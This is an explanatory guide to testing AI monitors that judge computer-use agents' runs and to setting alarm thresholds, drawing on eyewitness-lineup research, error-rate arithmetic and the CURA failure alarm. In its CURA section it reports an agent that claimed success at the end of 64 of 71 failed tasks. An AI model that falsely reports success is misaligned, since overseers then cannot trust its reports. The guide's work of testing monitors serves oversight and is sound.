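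An extra 43 seconds per review would add about 72 minutes to 100 reviews. Reviewing an agent's run can take far longer than reviewing a scan. Labelling for OSReward took 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run, shared among three annotators and the senior reviewers. Few operators have time for that on every run, so they should reserve careful review for runs where the monitor abstains, where the screen and the stored data disagree, or where a false acceptance would have serious consequences.

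## How to test a monitor and set its alarm threshold

An operator who reviews only some of a monitor's verdicts needs to know how often the unreviewed ones are wrong. Published scores are only a rough guide, because accuracy depends on the setting. When Sun and colleagues compared judges with the checking programs of three older benchmarks, agreement varied far more between platforms than between judges. The best judges reached nearly 90% agreement on phones and came within about six points of that on websites, but agreement was much lower on desktop software.

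The operator therefore has to test the monitor on the work it will do. Suppose the monitor judges whether an agent's order at an online shop went through. Five tests, run in this order, cover its most likely errors.

| Test | Example | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases from the intended setting | Real orders that people have checked | The judge accepts a failed order or rejects a good one |
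| Event expected but absent | The agent clicked "Place order", but the payment form is still open | The judge reports a confirmation |
| Blank or swapped image | A black screenshot, or one from another order | The judge writes a normal-looking report |
| Reworded question | "Is there a completed order?" instead of "Did the order go through?" | The verdict changes although the screenshot is the same |
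| Repeated run | The identical request, sent ten times | The verdict changes although nothing else did |

The labelled cases should match the judge's job. If it will rule on whole runs, testing it on single steps isn't enough. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei, 2026) found that models guarding computer agents could do well on isolated actions and still leave gaps when keeping a whole task safe.

### Lineups without the culprit

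Psychologists have long used absent-event tests on witnesses by showing them lineups that leave out the culprit. *Perpetrator pose reinstatement during a lineup test increases discrimination accuracy* explains that such a lineup represents a real situation in which the police have an innocent suspect who fits the description. Any pick from this lineup is wrong, so it helps researchers detect witnesses who are simply eager to guess. If they used only lineups that contained the culprit, they could easily mistake such a witness for a good one.

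The absent cases have to resemble the others, or a judge could pass the test by noticing an irrelevant difference. In *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, participants saw one of two crime videos, and culprits from the video they hadn't seen served as their innocent suspects. The same face could then be guilty for one participant and innocent for another. For the shop, an operator can take the confirmation pages for an order of paper and an order of envelopes, then show the judge each page and ask about both orders. The swapped recordings in AgentHorizon followed the same principle.

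Fillers also help reveal guessing, because the police know that a witness who picks one is wrong. Bell and colleagues point out that in a fair six-person lineup, a witness who guesses picks a filler five times out of six. Real witnesses guess too. *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions* cites a field study of 1,039 police lineups in which about 40% of identifications were of fillers.

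An operator could use fillers in live work, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the agent reports an order number. The judge gets a list of that number and five invented ones, and has to pick the one on the screenshot or answer "none". If it picks an invented number in 10 of 100 cases, and its guesses are spread evenly over the list, it would also have picked the agent's number by guessing in about two more. This method appears to be untested with VLMs.

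Researchers use the same division to estimate the risk that a witness will pick an innocent suspect from a lineup. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* puts this risk at 4.9% for six-person lineups, which implies that about 29% of witnesses picked someone when the culprit was absent. But according to *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions*, the division understates the risk if the suspect stands out. The invented order numbers should therefore have the same length and format as real ones.

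Decoy numbers shouldn't be almost identical to the agent's number, because a decoy that differs by one digit mostly tests whether the judge can read small print. *Lineup fairness* describes research in which fillers who fitted the culprit's description reduced false identifications more than they reduced correct ones, but fillers chosen to look like the suspect can be too similar.

### Changing the picture, the wording or nothing

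The Mirage study showed why an operator should test with missing images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses a fuller test that pairs each of 1,000 questions with the right image, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one. The right image is included because a model could pass the other three by declining everything. After the paper's extra training, one model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, depending only on the random seed used in training.

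In the rewording test, overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLM judges whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were literal or figurative in 200 sentences. The prompt told the judges to ignore any attached image, but attaching one still changed about 20% of their answers, whether or not the image fitted the sentence. Deleting that instruction changed 11.6% of answers. Agreement with human annotators stayed between 53.7% and 54.7% with and without images because the changes cancelled out.

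The operator should therefore compare verdicts case by case as well as in total. The 20% figure may not apply to order pages, since idioms are a very different task and people found these idioms hard to label too.

Software can generate some of the variations. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing judges of text. The tool can rephrase or reformat an answer, which shouldn't change the judge's verdict, or rewrite it to break a rule, which should change it. Reformatting often caused more trouble than rephrasing. The tool can also insert violations into records of agents' work, but people had to correct 14 of 16 such records, so operators should check generated cases before using them.

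Estimates of how often judges contradict themselves on identical input vary widely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found an average flip rate of 13.6% for text judges that chose between two answers, with rates above 20% on more than a quarter of the questions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found at least 95.5% agreement over five runs. It set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and its judges may also have had an easier task than choosing between two similar answers.

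Five runs can miss an unstable case. If a judge gives the opposite verdict 10% of the time, all five runs will still agree 59% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict from 50 runs with 95% probability.

All five tests use ordinary cases, which do not show how a monitor fares when someone tries to mislead it.

### How many cases are enough

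A judge that makes no errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of about 3%. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so higher error rates are unlikely.

| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

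A judge that catches all 10 failures in a test of 100 runs could still accept a quarter of failed runs in later use. If one run in ten fails, collecting 100 failures takes about 1,000 ordinary runs, so adding failures deliberately is usually easier. Ten screenshots of the same faulty page don't count as ten cases, because the judge will probably make the same mistake on all of them.

If a monitor makes five errors in 100 test cases, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Small tests are also bad at ranking judges for this reason. In Dev and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 69% of the inserted violations and three other judges caught 88%, a difference of only three records out of 16.

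### Wrong labels and later changes

Wrong labels can make even a perfect judge appear to make mistakes. When Sun and colleagues re-examined 373 candidates for OSReward's hard portion, they found that annotators had mislabelled 18 of them, or about 5%. If a test has 900 successes and 100 failures, and annotators mislabel 2% of the successes as failures, a perfect judge would appear to accept 18 of 118 failed runs, or 15%.

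The operator should recheck both the cases where the judge and the label disagree and a random sample of the cases where they agree, without showing the reviewers the judge's verdict. Rechecking the disagreements alone can only raise the judge's measured accuracy, because every corrected label turns an apparent error into a right answer.

Tests that swap the correct image for another of the same kind need particular care. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to swapped images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank ones.

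A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and interface. The operator should repeat the tests when any of these changes, including when the shop redesigns its website or the agent gets a new model. Running the same cases before and after a change makes the effect easy to see. The operator also needs some new cases, because repeatedly adjusting the prompt to one set may produce a prompt that works well only on that set.

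### When failures are rare

A judge with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it reports a failure. On OSReward, the most accurate judge caught 88.9% of failures and wrongly flagged 8.9% of successes. If H and F are these two rates and π is the share of runs that fail, the share of flags that are right is

πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to 1,000 runs.

| Failed runs | Failures flagged | Failures missed | Successes flagged | Flags that are right |
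|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 533 | 67 | 36 | 94% |
| 100 | 89 | 11 | 80 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 88 | 9% |

The judge is equally good at telling successful runs from failed ones in all three rows. OSReward is closest to the top row because more than half of its runs failed, while a company with a reliable agent may be closer to the bottom row.

Even at 9%, the judge can be useful. Someone who reviews the 97 flagged runs will find about nine of the ten failures without opening the other 903. But the company shouldn't let a flag cancel an order automatically, because about nine in ten cancellations would be mistakes.

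### CURA, an alarm with a limit on false alarms

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm that can go off while an agent is still working, with a statistical guarantee on how often it goes off during successful runs. The alarm looks for signs that the agent is struggling. It isn't a VLM and doesn't decide whether the screen shows a completed task.

In a test on 361 OSWorld tasks, an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus completed 290, and 64 of its 71 failures ended with a claim of success. The agent never used its command for declaring failure. This may be partly because its instructions reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told it not to question an earlier ruling that the task was feasible.

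At each step, CURA measures six things:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step is for its type of action, based on its duration, the amount of text and the change on the screen
- how much the next screen differs from the prediction of a simple model fitted to successful runs
- how much text the agent produces
- how the agent's visits are spread over different screens
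- how different the screens are from earlier ones

CURA puts the six on a common scale and combines them into a score S<sub>t</sub>, which is higher when the step looks more worrying. It then updates a running total:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub> − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. Starting from zero, scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 2.0 give totals of 0, 1.0 and 2.5. One odd step usually isn't enough to set off the alarm, but the total grows over a long series of them.

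Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they did not use to fit the signals, so this step requires no failed runs. They start with a strict threshold and loosen it as long as a statistical test can rule out a false alarm rate above the chosen limit. If the limit is 10%, they can be 95% confident that at most 10% of successful runs will set off the alarm.

The guarantee assumes that future successful runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the false alarm rate tripled. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches, or what share of its alarms are real. With false alarms at the 10% limit, if 10 runs in 1,000 failed, about 7% of alarms would be real.

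The table compares CURA with two simpler alarms, which go off when the agent has produced too much text or taken too many steps.

| Limit on false alarms | CURA: false alarms | CURA: failures caught | Text alarm: failures caught | Step alarm: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

CURA's advantage is clearest at the loosest setting, but the text alarm did slightly better at the strictest setting. The comparison probably favours the simpler alarms a little, because they were tested on the same runs used to set their thresholds. At the 10% limit, CURA's alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end of the run, which leaves time to step in.

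The alarm works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the word processor and media player. In those cases, the agent usually made its mistake quickly and stopped. CURA also can't detect an agent that smoothly carries out a wrong plan. These figures are rough because they come from only 71 failures by one agent, and OSWorld's checking programs may have wrongly marked some successes as failures.

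### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of a failure that nobody catches in time. If a run has probability p of failing, ignoring it costs pM on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p)A. An alarm is therefore cheaper when

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose a monitor watches an agent that enters invoices. If a false alarm costs $4 of someone's time and a missed failure costs $40 to fix, the operator should set the monitor to raise an alarm whenever the chance of failure is above 4/(4 + 40), or about 9%. An abstention also takes someone's time, so the calculation should include it.

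This rule needs a well-calibrated probability, which many monitors don't provide. The alternative is to use test results to add up the cost of the errors at each threshold. The table shows these totals for 1,000 runs with CURA's three settings.

| Setting | Cost with 100 failures | Cost with 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $4,000 | $400 |
| 5% limit | $3,108 | $379 |
| 10% limit | $2,562 | $458 |
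| 20% limit | $2,264 | $730 |

The loosest setting costs the least when there are 100 failures. With only 10 failures, it costs almost twice as much as having no alarm, because the alarm has far fewer failures to catch and slightly more successful runs to interrupt.

The table optimistically assumes that someone can rescue every run the alarm catches. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, ready to step in when the alarm went off. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and 23 of the 70 tasks succeeded, though some might have succeeded on a second attempt without its help. If only half of the caught failures could be rescued, the 10% and 20% limits would cost about the same with 100 failures, and having no alarm would cost the least with 10.

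Camera monitors usually have to detect rarer events. In the fight test by Benschop and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA 3 differed mainly in how readily they reported a fight, much like one monitor set at two different thresholds. Suppose a car park's camera records 10,000 clips a week, 10 of which show a fight, and a guard spends 15 seconds on each false alarm.

| | VideoLLaMA 3 | Qwen2.5-VL |
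|---|---|---|
| Fights caught, of 10 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| False alarms | 849 | 2,448 |
| Guard's time on false alarms | 3.5 hours | 10.2 hours |

Qwen2.5-VL raises about 1,140 more false alarms for each additional fight it catches, and checking them takes the guard almost five hours. An operator might accept that if fights in the car park often end in serious injury.

An operator can reasonably set a low threshold for showing a clip to a guard, provided that the guard has to confirm the fight before anyone calls the police. If every alarm sent a police car, even VideoLLaMA 3 would send more than 800 a week to false alarms. An estimate of staff time would also leave out the kind of harm that the students at Kenwood High School experienced.
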